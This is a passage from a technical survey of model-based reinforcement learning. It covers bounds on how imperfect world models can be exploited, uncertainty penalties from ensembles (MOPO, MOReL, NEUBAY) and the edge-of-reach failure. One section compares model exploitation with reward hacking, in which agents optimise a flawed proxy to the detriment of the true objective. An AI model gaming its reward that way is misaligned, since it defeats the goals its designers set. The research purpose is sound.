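Since small inversions may not matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. For that to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. If the simulation lemma keeps every error at or below ε, no such pair exists. Solving Lobel and Parr's bound for the horizon gives the longest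 effective horizon at which this is certain:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of 1, which is the value of one step at full reward, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error δ of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so making the error 100 times smaller makes the horizon only about nine times as long.

The allowed horizon grows this slowly with accuracy partly because the tolerance is fixed. An inversion of 1 is 9 percent of the highest possible return at a horizon of 11 steps, but only 1 percent at 101. If the designer instead tolerates inversions of up to 10 percent of the highest possible return, the horizon allowed by the same bound grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

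| One-step error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The formula is exact in the worst case. In one such case, a state gives a reward of 1 per step and offers two actions. In reality, the first action always keeps the agent there, and the second has a 1 percent chance of moving it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The model has the two actions swapped. At an effective horizon of 11, always staying is worth 11 and always risking the slip is worth 10. Always taking the first action is therefore better by exactly 1 in reality and worse by exactly 1 in the model. With any longer horizon, both margins exceed the tolerance.

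Most errors do less harm than that. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also examines pairs of three-state models at γ = 0.9, comparing policies that differ in a single action probability. One pair, with δ = 0.81, had inversions of at most 0.66, where the bound allowed 8.79. Another pair was closer, with δ = 0.64, but had inversions of up to 4.35, where the bound allowed 8.52. The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to the size of the worst inversion, even in a very small environment.

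δ is a maximum over all states and actions, which is the harder problem for a real agent. If the agent has never tried some action in some state, the model's prediction there may be entirely wrong, making δ = 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

Kearns and Singh avoided this problem by applying the lemma only to known states. In E3's model, every transition out of the known states leads to a single state that gives no reward and has no exit. They proved that either some policy earns nearly the best possible return while staying within the known states, or some policy has a good chance of soon leaving them and learning something new.

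### Comparison with reward hacking

The definition of exploitation follows an earlier one for *reward hacking*, in which an agent optimises an imperfect stand-in for the true reward but scores badly on the true reward itself. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the stand-in rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the true ranking. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, it never reverses the true ranking of any two choices of rooms.

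Skalse and colleagues proved that inversions are unavoidable for reward functions, as they are for world models, on policy sets containing an open set. Their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the rewards. Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because an error in one transition changes where all later steps begin. The newer theorem on world models therefore needed a different proof, and it yields the reward hacking result as a special case.

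Every case of model exploitation can also be described as reward hacking. To do this, we keep the real environment and replace the world model with a new reward function that rewards whatever the wrongly preferred policy does more often than the better one. For the robot, this function would reward stepping on the wet tile and penalize stepping on the squares along the dry route. The wet route would then score higher in the real environment, just as it did in the faulty model. However, this construction is only guaranteed to reproduce one inverted pair, not the rest of the model's ranking.

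An error in a transition model can't always reproduce the effect of changing the reward function. Suppose one function gives reward for pressing a left button and another for pressing a right button, wherever the agent is. The two functions rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. An error in the transition model couldn't cause that reversal, because it would change only the agent's predicted location, which doesn't affect the reward.

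The two problems also differ when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for almost any such list, each reward function has a simplified or altered stand-in that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it and never reverses the order of two policies. Their proof gradually turns the reward function into its opposite. The first pair of policies to reverse must tie before it does, and the reward function at that point has the required properties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a technical condition missing from their proof.

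No such guarantee exists for transition models. The counterexample in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step, and the third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The third policy ranks between the other two whatever the transition probabilities are.

This counterexample is fairly benign, since every model ranks the three policies correctly and none is exploitable. The guarantee fails only because there are no non-equivalent models to choose from. But limiting the policies to a finite list does not prevent exploitation in general, since the robot's model gets the order wrong even when the wet and dry routes are the only two policies available. It remains an open question which conditions on a task and a finite list would ensure that a non-trivial, non-equivalent model is safe.

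### Limits of the theorem

The theorem proves that an inverted pair exists, but not that training will find one or that the agent will lose much if it does. In the example with two decisions, the model undervalues y and therefore misranks some pairs of policies. But getting both decisions right every time ranks highest both in the model and in reality, so an optimiser that found the model's top-ranked policy would have found the best real one.

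Skalse and colleagues also concede that their own definition is arguably too strict. It counts pairs in which the stand-in undervalues some complicated and excellent policy that training would hardly ever come across. For example, they say an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest weighting such pairs by how likely training is to encounter them, but that would require assumptions about the optimiser. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects more strongly, arguing that a definition is too restrictive if only rescaled versions of the true reward pass it, and that a definition of hacking should also specify how low the true reward has to fall.

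Work on how much data an agent needs points the same way. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a University of Washington lecture, compares the cost of estimating the value of every policy to within ε with the cost of finding a single policy within ε of the best. For S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the two guarantees require the following numbers of samples:

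- every policy's value: S²A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)
- one near-optimal policy: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

With 1,000 states and an effective horizon of 100, the first number is 100,000 times the second. Estimating the transition probabilities and planning in the resulting model achieves the second number, and no other method can do substantially better. A model can therefore produce a very good policy long before its estimates for all other policies are reliable.

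This result assumes that the agent can sample every action in every state equally often, which removes the gaps in the data that cause most exploitation. An agent that learns from its own experience or from a fixed dataset cannot sample this way. Jamieson's result shows that misranked pairs are often harmless when the data covers everything, but not that they are harmless in states the agent has never visited.

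The theorem covers only finite numbers of states and actions, and it assumes that the agent observes the full state. It also requires the policy set to contain an open set, which means that the action probabilities in each state can be adjusted independently. The Doom policy had only 1,088 weights to cover a vastly larger number of situations, so adjusting it for one situation changed it in others. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to such policies. Part of the argument carries over, because if some small change to the weights raises the real value and lowers the predicted one, the policies before and after the change form an inverted pair, but the step that rules out every other possibility no longer holds.

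### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

If a designer can't make the model more accurate, the remaining option in the safe-horizon formula is to shorten the horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) had already shown that this can produce better policies, even when the designer cares about the long run. The agent plans with a discount factor γ lower than the true one, γ*, but the designer still evaluates the resulting policy using γ*.

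"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" explains the benefit of planning with a shorter horizon as a reduction in overfitting, where a learner with too many options fits the accidents of its data. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so one policy is best whatever the transition probabilities are (barring ties). As γ grows, more policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. With 10 states and two actions, the number rises from one to at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. A planner with a long horizon therefore has more ways to be misled by a poorly estimated model.

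Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss. Suppose the agent has n samples of each action in each state, and let N be the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning discount factor. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − p, no more than

(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + [2 / (1 − γ)²] √(ln(2SAN/p) / 2n)

The first term bounds the loss from short-sighted planning, which vanishes as γ approaches γ*. The second bounds the loss from trusting an estimated model, which grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulates. Some intermediate γ usually minimises the sum. However, the bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. For 10 states, two actions and γ = γ* = 0.99, it is still about 500 after 10,000 samples of every action in every state, although the highest possible return is 100.

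Their experiments are better evidence. They generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and two actions each, set the true discount factor to 0.99, and estimated models from between 5 and 50 short trajectories. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of no more than three steps. They found the same pattern in a planner that had a correct simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. It did best at an intermediate depth, which increased with the number of simulations.

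Random environments probably make short horizons look better than they are. Each action can lead to any of five of the ten states, so a bad choice rarely has lasting consequences. In the robot's grid, the reward on the dry route comes three moves later, so a planner with a discount factor below about 0.79 prefers the wet tile even with a perfect model. Shortening the horizon that far to guard against a faulty model would make the planner choose the wet tile, which is the mistake the shorter horizon was meant to prevent.

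Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, criticise the 2015 bounds for ignoring such differences between environments. Their bound depends on how strongly the agent's actions affect the next state and on how much value varies between states. If the actions hardly affect the next state, the agent loses little by planning over a short horizon. They also find support for shorter horizons when the agent observes only part of the state, as most real agents do.

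Since δ is unknown in practice, Jiang and colleagues tried choosing the discount factor by cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, planned in a model estimated from two of them, and evaluated the policy in a model estimated from the third. The loss was close to that of the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data. But all three parts come from the same experience, so the check can't detect model errors in situations that no trajectory reached.

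## Ensembles, uncertainty penalties and shortened rollouts

An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained world models. Its members make nearly the same forecast where the data determines what happens next, but they extrapolate differently where it doesn't. Their disagreement can therefore signal that a forecast may be unreliable, even when the data contains no outcome to check it against. Researchers have used these differences to average out errors, lower rewards, keep policies out of parts of the world model and decide when to stop an imagined rollout.

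### How members come to disagree

The members of an ensemble usually have the same architecture but start from different random weights and train on different data. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained four networks from different starting weights and gave each the training examples in a different order. In a *bootstrap* ensemble, each member trains on its own random sample of the record, taken with replacement. A sample as large as the record leaves out about 37 percent of the transitions and includes some of the others several times.

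To measure disagreement, one gives every member the same state s and action a and compares the results. If μᵢ(s, a) is the next state that member i expects, Kidambi and colleagues take the greatest distance between any two members:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use the standard deviation of the members' forecasts instead.

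Disagreement among ensemble members responds more to missing data than to noise, because a member trained on squared error learns to predict the average outcome, and estimates of an average converge as data accumulates. If each member estimates a loaded die's chance of a six from its own throws, the estimates converge as the throws add up, even though the next throw stays random.

Many world models also forecast a spread, σᵢ, around their mean. The variance of the whole ensemble's forecast then splits into two parts:

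total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. If each member has seen 100 throws of the die, the first part is about 0.25 and the second is about 0.0025.

Where there is no training data, each network's forecast depends on its starting weights and how it happens to extrapolate. The forecasts often differ, though nothing guarantees that they will. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) mapped the errors and uncertainty of a world model trained on a small maze, and found high uncertainty where the model mispredicted.

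### Practising in several models at once

Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). PETS evaluates each candidate plan in several members of an ensemble of learned world models and averages the returns. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it matched two leading methods that use no world model, with 8 times less experience than one and 125 times less than the other.

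PETS searches for a plan at every step. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, instead used an ensemble to train a policy. They had seen policies exploit regions where a single network had been trained on too little data. Their method, ME-TRPO, picks a random member of the ensemble for each imagined step, so a trick that works in only one member usually fails. It also tests the policy in each member separately and ends the round of practice when the policy stops improving in enough of them. ME-TRPO needed much less real experience than methods without a world model.

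The earlier example of 1,000 worthless plans shows how much averaging can help. The best of the 100 poorly modelled plans looked worth about 2.5. If five ensemble members made independent errors, averaging their estimates would reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.45. The best plan would then look worth about 1.1, which still overestimates its value.

However, averaging ignores how much the ensemble members' estimates differ. If one member's estimate of a plan's value is 100 and the other four estimates are 0, the plan scores 20, the same as a plan for which all five estimates are 20. An agent that can return to the real environment may benefit from trying the plan with conflicting estimates to learn which was right, but an offline agent can't run that test.

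### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, dealt with compounding errors by starting each rollout from a recorded real state and imagining only a few steps. Because these states can come from any point in an episode, the agent can practise the later parts without first passing through hundreds of predicted states, as it would if it imagined the whole episode from the start. On a simulated four-legged robot, their method, MBPO, did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a world model did after 3 million.

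Shortening rollouts can make them much more accurate. In the earlier example of a system that magnifies small differences, the gap was 11.6 after 50 steps but only 0.06 after five. Short rollouts are also consistent with the reasoning behind the safe horizon, except that the agent's objective still includes rewards far beyond the last imagined step. A value network has to estimate those rewards, and MBPO trains it on a mixture of real and imagined transitions.

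MBPO also uses an ensemble, but its main protection is short rollouts, which don't stop the policy from choosing actions that the data never covered. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that MBPO did much better on fixed datasets than a standard method without a world model, but its results varied widely.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, keeps MBPO's short rollouts and changes the reward. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes it as one iteration of MBPO, since it trains the world model once and then only the policy. For every imagined step, MOPO replaces the reward r(s, a) with

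r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates the world model's error and λ sets the price of uncertainty. On the robot's grid, the wet route looks better than the dry one by 2.2 (8.1 against 5.9). If the ensemble is uncertain only about the wet tile, any penalty that takes more than 2.2 off the wet route's return makes the robot choose correctly.

Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for an ideal version, in which u(s, a) is always at least as large as the model's true error, measured by total variation distance as in the simulation lemma. A mistake in one transition affects the estimated return only through the value of the next state. For rewards between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so setting λ = γ/(1 − γ) makes the penalty at least as large as the error in return that each mistake can cause.

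Let U(π) be the expected discounted sum of u over the policy's imagined rollouts. The penalised return is J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λU(π), and it never exceeds the real return J(π). MOPO picks the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return, so for every other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

The first inequality holds because the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return, and the second because π̂ maximises the penalised return. The third holds because the model's estimate of π's return may be too low by up to λU(π), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π). The policy MOPO learns therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. If the data came from a reasonably good policy, the learned policy should be at least about as good as that one.

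This is more useful than a bound based on the largest error anywhere, which a single untried action can make worthless, because a large error counts against only the policies that run into it. But the theoretical penalty is severe. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of one percentage point cancels almost the whole reward of a perfect step. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ, and they concede that the estimate of u they use has no guarantee.

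MOPO bases that estimate on the largest spread σᵢ that any ensemble member forecasts, not on disagreement between members, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties as disagreement. Yu and colleagues wanted to capture uncertainty from both limited data and randomness in the environment, so their penalty can also fall on a transition that is random but well understood. When they tried disagreement instead, it did about as well on two standard datasets but worse on two tasks that required new behaviour.

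In one of those tasks, all the data showed HalfCheetah running, and the new reward was for jumping while running. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, and using disagreement as the penalty gave 3,577. Without any penalty the score was −981, with enormous variation between runs. In the other task, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, but the data showed it running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, slightly above the best recorded episode, while the version without a penalty scored 19. At 60 and 90 degrees, MOPO also failed.

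Yu and colleagues also tested MOPO on D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour for offline learning, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the other, which included expert behaviour from Hopper, a one-legged robot, MOPO scored 24 and MBPO scored 56, while a network that only imitated the data scored 112. MOPO also did worse than methods without a world model on data from a single half-trained policy. Yu and colleagues suspect this data had too little variety to train a good model.

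Researchers have since used penalties of this kind on physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalises epistemic uncertainty at each imagined step and combines this with an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

### Ending the episode in unknown states

MOReL, which appeared at about the same time as MOPO, uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. If the ensemble members' disagreement about a state-action pair exceeds a threshold, MOReL treats the pair as unknown. A policy that reaches an unknown pair in the world model moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward at every step. E3 used a similar construction to decide when to explore, but MOReL uses it to keep the policy away from unknown pairs.

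Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this altered model can exceed its real return only by an amount that depends on model errors in the known region and on errors about where episodes start. However, MOReL may miss the best policy if that policy soon enters the unknown region. They also show that in the worst case no offline method can do much better, because the data doesn't cover what happens there.

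In the first tests, on 20 datasets from four simulated robots, MOReL had the best average score on 12. Policies trained in the learned model without any safeguard did about as well as some earlier offline methods at first, but on three of the robots their real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of further training. With MOReL, performance rose almost steadily, and the return in the altered model never went far above the real return. Since only the safeguard differed, this is good evidence that the policies trained without it were exploiting the model.

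Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over a boundary because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. The published scores don't show which is better. Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL on the 12 D4RL datasets against 36.6 for MOPO, but Ni and colleagues list 70.3 for MOPO on a later version of the benchmark. Differences in data and tuning can evidently affect scores more than the choice of method.

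*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the imagined episode at the boundary with no further reward, whereas MOReL gives a large negative reward. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) discards unreliable rollouts and also gives the agent an intrinsic reward for exploring where the ensemble members disagree.

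### A good plan that no penalty selects

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of an uncertain plan, even though the plan can turn out better than the model predicts. Suppose an agent has three plans, and the ensemble estimates a return and an uncertainty for each.

| Plan | Predicted return | Uncertainty | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 1 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
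| B | 14 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 13 |

Without a penalty, the agent picks B and gets 3. Plan B keeps the highest score while 14 − 6λ > 10 − λ, that is, for any λ below 0.8. Above 0.8, the agent picks A and gets 9.5. The penalty has then prevented a bad choice, but the agent still misses C, which was worth 13.

No value of λ selects C, because C scores higher than B only when λ is above 1, and higher than A only when λ is below about 0.67. Moving from A to B gains 0.8 of predicted return for each added unit of uncertainty, whereas moving from A to C gains only about 0.67.

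MOPO's guarantee doesn't help here. For the penalty to cover B's overestimate of 11, λ must be at least 11/6, or about 1.83. With that λ, C scores 4.7, which is a valid but very loose lower bound on its true return of 13. The theorem guarantees a return of at least 5.8 because of A, and A comfortably meets that bound.

A threshold would do better in this case. If the agent may use any plan with an uncertainty of up to 5, it rules out B and picks C. But if B's uncertainty were 3, every threshold that admitted C would also admit B, and the agent would pick B for its higher predicted return. Neither rule can find C reliably, because the agent can't tell from the predicted return and the uncertainty whether the prediction is too high or too low.

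### Shared errors and arbitrary scales

Ensemble disagreement can't reveal an error that all the members share. If the robot's record contains only safe crossings of the wet tile, so does every bootstrap sample drawn from it, and each member is likely to predict a safe crossing. Because the members agree, the penalty is close to zero and the robot takes the wet route. Robot datasets that consist mostly of successful demonstrations could cause the same problem on a larger scale, with every member predicting that the gripper will pick up the fruit.

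Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and half of its variance is common to all members. Averaging five members reduces the standard deviation only to 0.77, and averaging infinitely many reduces it to 0.71. The members' disagreement reflects only the half of the variance that isn't shared. Members that use the same encoder would also share its faults, so if it represents a maze incorrectly, all of their predictions can be wrong.

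There is little direct evidence on how often the members of a trained ensemble share errors. Ni and colleagues note that an ensemble needs diverse members to represent the plausible worlds well. Their method's average score on D4RL rose from 66 with five members to 72 with 20 and 80 with 100. The additional members must have contributed something different, but the comparison doesn't show how much error all 100 had in common.

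Another difficulty is that disagreement is a distance between states, whereas a penalty has to be in units of reward. Two ensemble members may disagree strongly about the colour of a wall and only slightly about whether the robot will fall, although only the fall matters. MOBILE, a successor to MOPO, therefore compares the values that the members imply for an action, so a disagreement that doesn't affect the return adds no penalty. The penalty then depends on the value network, which has errors of its own.

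Designers usually set the scale by trying several values of λ, or several thresholds, and keeping the best. Ni and colleagues tuned their own method by testing policies in the true environment, and they say this is common practice, including for the methods they compare. An agent with only a fixed dataset couldn't run such tests. The benchmark scores therefore show how well a method can work with good settings, but not how a user would find those settings offline.

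### Failures with a perfect model

Policies can fail even when the world model has no errors. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. This reduced the penalties to zero, because a perfect model has no uncertainty to penalise, and on most datasets the policies became much worse.

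The table compares MOBILE with a learned model, MOBILE with the true simulator, and RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. Walker2d is a two-legged robot. "Medium" data comes from a half-trained policy, "mixed" data from its whole training history, and "medium-expert" data includes expert behaviour.

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
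|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

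Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics. That description fits five of the nine datasets. On two of the HalfCheetah datasets, using the true dynamics made almost no difference.

They trace the failure to the short rollouts. The value network learns by updating its estimate for an action from the reward and its own estimate for the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

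Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, at most one square per step. Its data covers squares 1 to 5, and each imagined rollout starts from one of those squares and lasts two steps. The robot can reach square 6 in one step and act again from there. It can reach square 7 only on the last step, so it never acts from square 7. Sims and colleagues call a state like square 7 *edge-of-reach*.

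The network's estimate for square 7 is therefore arbitrary, yet training uses it to update the estimate for square 6. If the network assigns square 7 a value of 50 when its true value is 0, then with γ = 0.9 the move from square 6 to square 7 looks worth 45, and the move before it 40.5. The policy then heads for square 7, and training never corrects the error. Because the network generalises, raising the estimate for square 6 may also raise the estimate for square 7, and the estimates can then grow without limit.

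Sims and colleagues confirmed this mechanism in a simple two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics. Rollouts lasted 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. The policy improved at first, then drifted towards edge-of-reach states, and in the end its behaviour was unrelated to the reward. Training succeeded when the experimenters supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, which were 0.4 percent of the states.

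They also looked for signs of ordinary model exploitation on the standard robots. Without a penalty, the value estimates exceeded 10 billion, which would require rewards of about 100 million per step in the world model. In the three datasets they checked, the average reward per step in the learned model was between 2 and 5, and no higher than in the true environment. The policy was pursuing false values that the value network had assigned to states beyond the last imagined step, rather than false rewards in the world model.

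Sims and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties work largely by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the world model is also uncertain. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the uncertainty of the value estimates was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These figures support the explanation, but they also show that the two measures overlap only partly.

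RAVL trains an ensemble of value networks and leaves the world model's rewards unchanged. Each update uses their lowest estimate of the next state's value. The estimates differ most for states whose values the networks were never trained to predict, so taking the lowest mainly affects the edge-of-reach states. With a learned model, RAVL roughly matched the best existing methods without penalizing model uncertainty.

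The finding has limits. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate over short rollouts on these benchmarks, which leaves little room for model exploitation. On tasks with camera images, where the models are more complex, keeping a model-uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL improved their results. Their comparison also runs every penalty with the same short-rollout procedure. According to Ni and colleagues, MOReL can plan over as many as 500 steps, so its original version may not fail in the same way.

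### Long rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues go further. They argue that the agent should imagine much longer rollouts, because short ones make it depend on unreliable value estimates, and that it should drop the penalties, because they make it pass up good actions. Their method, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), trains a policy to do well on average across the worlds that fit the data. The ensemble represents these worlds, with each member weighted equally.

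A two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers, shows why this could be better than caution. One arm pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble on such data and found that its members disagreed about ten times as much on the unseen arm as on the known one. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent therefore always pulls the known arm, however good the other one is.

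NEUBAY's policy has a memory and trains in ensemble members that assign the unseen arm very different odds. It learns to try that arm a few times and then commit to whichever arm looks better. Suppose it spends 10 of 100 pulls on the test and then chooses correctly. It averages 0.9 per pull if the unseen arm pays out 90 percent of the time, and 0.46 if that arm pays out only 10 percent of the time. The cautious agent averages 0.5 in both cases. In the experiments, NEUBAY also lost a little when the unseen arm was worse and gained clearly when it was better.

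The policy needs a consistent world to learn this behaviour, so NEUBAY keeps the same ensemble member for a whole rollout, whereas ME-TRPO draws a new one at each step. The policy also has to be able to experiment once it is in use, which is not always safe. A robot near a staircase, for example, may not get another try after a mistake. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing uncertainty penalties back where safety is critical.

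NEUBAY still measures disagreement, but only to decide when to end a rollout. It computes the disagreement for every state-action pair in the dataset and takes the largest value as its limit. A rollout continues until the disagreement exceeds that limit or the episode ends. Unlike MOReL, NEUBAY adds no penalty when it cuts a rollout short, and it uses the value network to estimate the return that would have followed.

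Longer rollouts reduce the weight of that estimate. After H imagined steps, it is multiplied by γᴴ in the return, which for γ = 0.99 is 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. The rest of the return comes from imagined rewards, which can be fairly accurate if the world model generalises well. The agent therefore relies less on the value network and more on the world model, so compounding errors become the main danger.

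The cut-off limits those errors by stopping a rollout before it enters regions of high disagreement, and layer normalisation does so by restricting how far the predicted state can move in a single step. Without layer normalisation, predictions in one test diverged after about 10 steps.

With these measures, the 75th percentile of rollout length was typically between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, while MBPO-style methods usually stop after 20 or fewer. When Ni and colleagues ended rollouts earlier by lowering the disagreement limit from the maximum in the data to the 90th percentile, NEUBAY's average score on D4RL's 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80 to 23, and its value estimates rose far above the real returns. Without a penalty, then, stopping too early did more harm than letting model errors build up.

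### Where penalties still do better

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It set a new best average score on seven of them, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. It raised the best score from 95.5 to 106.4 on a Walker2d dataset from a half-trained policy, and from 74.1 to 91.3 on a dataset in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen. But its average score on each benchmark was still lower than that of the best cautious method that uses a world model.

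| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's results depend strongly on the dataset. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, and on 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. This fits the bandit example. An agent gains little by staying close to the recorded behaviour when that behaviour is poor. If the behaviour is decent but the data covers only a narrow range, the agent loses less by being cautious, and the ensemble may predict poorly outside that range.

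To isolate the effect of the penalty, Ni and colleagues added one to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. A small penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged, at about 80, while the largest reduced it to 57. The effect varied widely between datasets. A penalty raised the score from 54 to 106 on Hopper data from a half-trained policy. On Hopper data from a random policy, it raised the score from 25 to 48, a higher score than any earlier method's. On human demonstrations with the pen, the score rose from 21 to 36. Each of these gains needed a different λ. The comparison may also understate how much penalties can help, because Ni and colleagues had chosen the other settings for the version without one.

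Penalties didn't explain every win by a cautious method. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. On the four mazes NEUBAY could partly solve, adding even a small penalty cut its average score from 43 to 5. The leading method on AntMaze is cautious in a different way, by deliberately learning low value estimates.

Long rollouts can also be combined with uncertainty penalties. Ni and colleagues point to ADM-v2, a method developed at the same time, which simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and penalises uncertainty. In its tests, the longest rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was weak.

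## Correcting the world model while the policy trains

An uncertainty penalty steers the policy away from an error in the world model but leaves the error in place. Correcting the error requires changing the model. An agent that can still act in the real environment can conveniently collect the data for this, because its policy leads it to the states where the model's errors matter. Other methods change the model's training objective or ask a human judge.

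### Going back for more data

Suppose the robot's record contains three crossings of the wet tile, all safe, and the model estimates the chance of a skid as the fraction of recorded crossings that ended in one. The short route looks worth 8.1, so the robot tries it for real. If it skids, the estimate rises to one in four, and the short route still looks slightly better than the dry one, at 6.1 against 5.9. A second skid raises the estimate to two in five and lowers the short route's value to 4.9, so the robot switches to the dry route.

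Engineers have long worked this way, refitting a model whenever the controller built on it disappoints. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the practice into an algorithm with a guarantee:

1. Find a good policy for the current model.
2. Run that policy in the real system and record what happens. Collect about as many transitions from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's controller.
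3. Add both to all the earlier data, refit the model to the whole collection, and start again.

The guarantee is easiest to understand next to the one for a model fitted once. Let δ̄ be the model's average one-step error on its training data, in total variation distance. Let c(π) be the largest ratio between how often policy π visits some state and action and how often the exploration data does. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy π̂ optimised in a model fitted once falls short of any other policy π by at most

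[c(π̂) + c(π)] γδ̄ / (1 − γ)²

plus whatever the optimiser itself missed. The trouble comes from c(π̂). If the learned policy spends a fifth of its time in situations that make up a thousandth of the data, c(π̂) is at least 200, and a tiny average error guarantees nothing. The designer can't know this ratio in advance, and optimisation tends to make it large.

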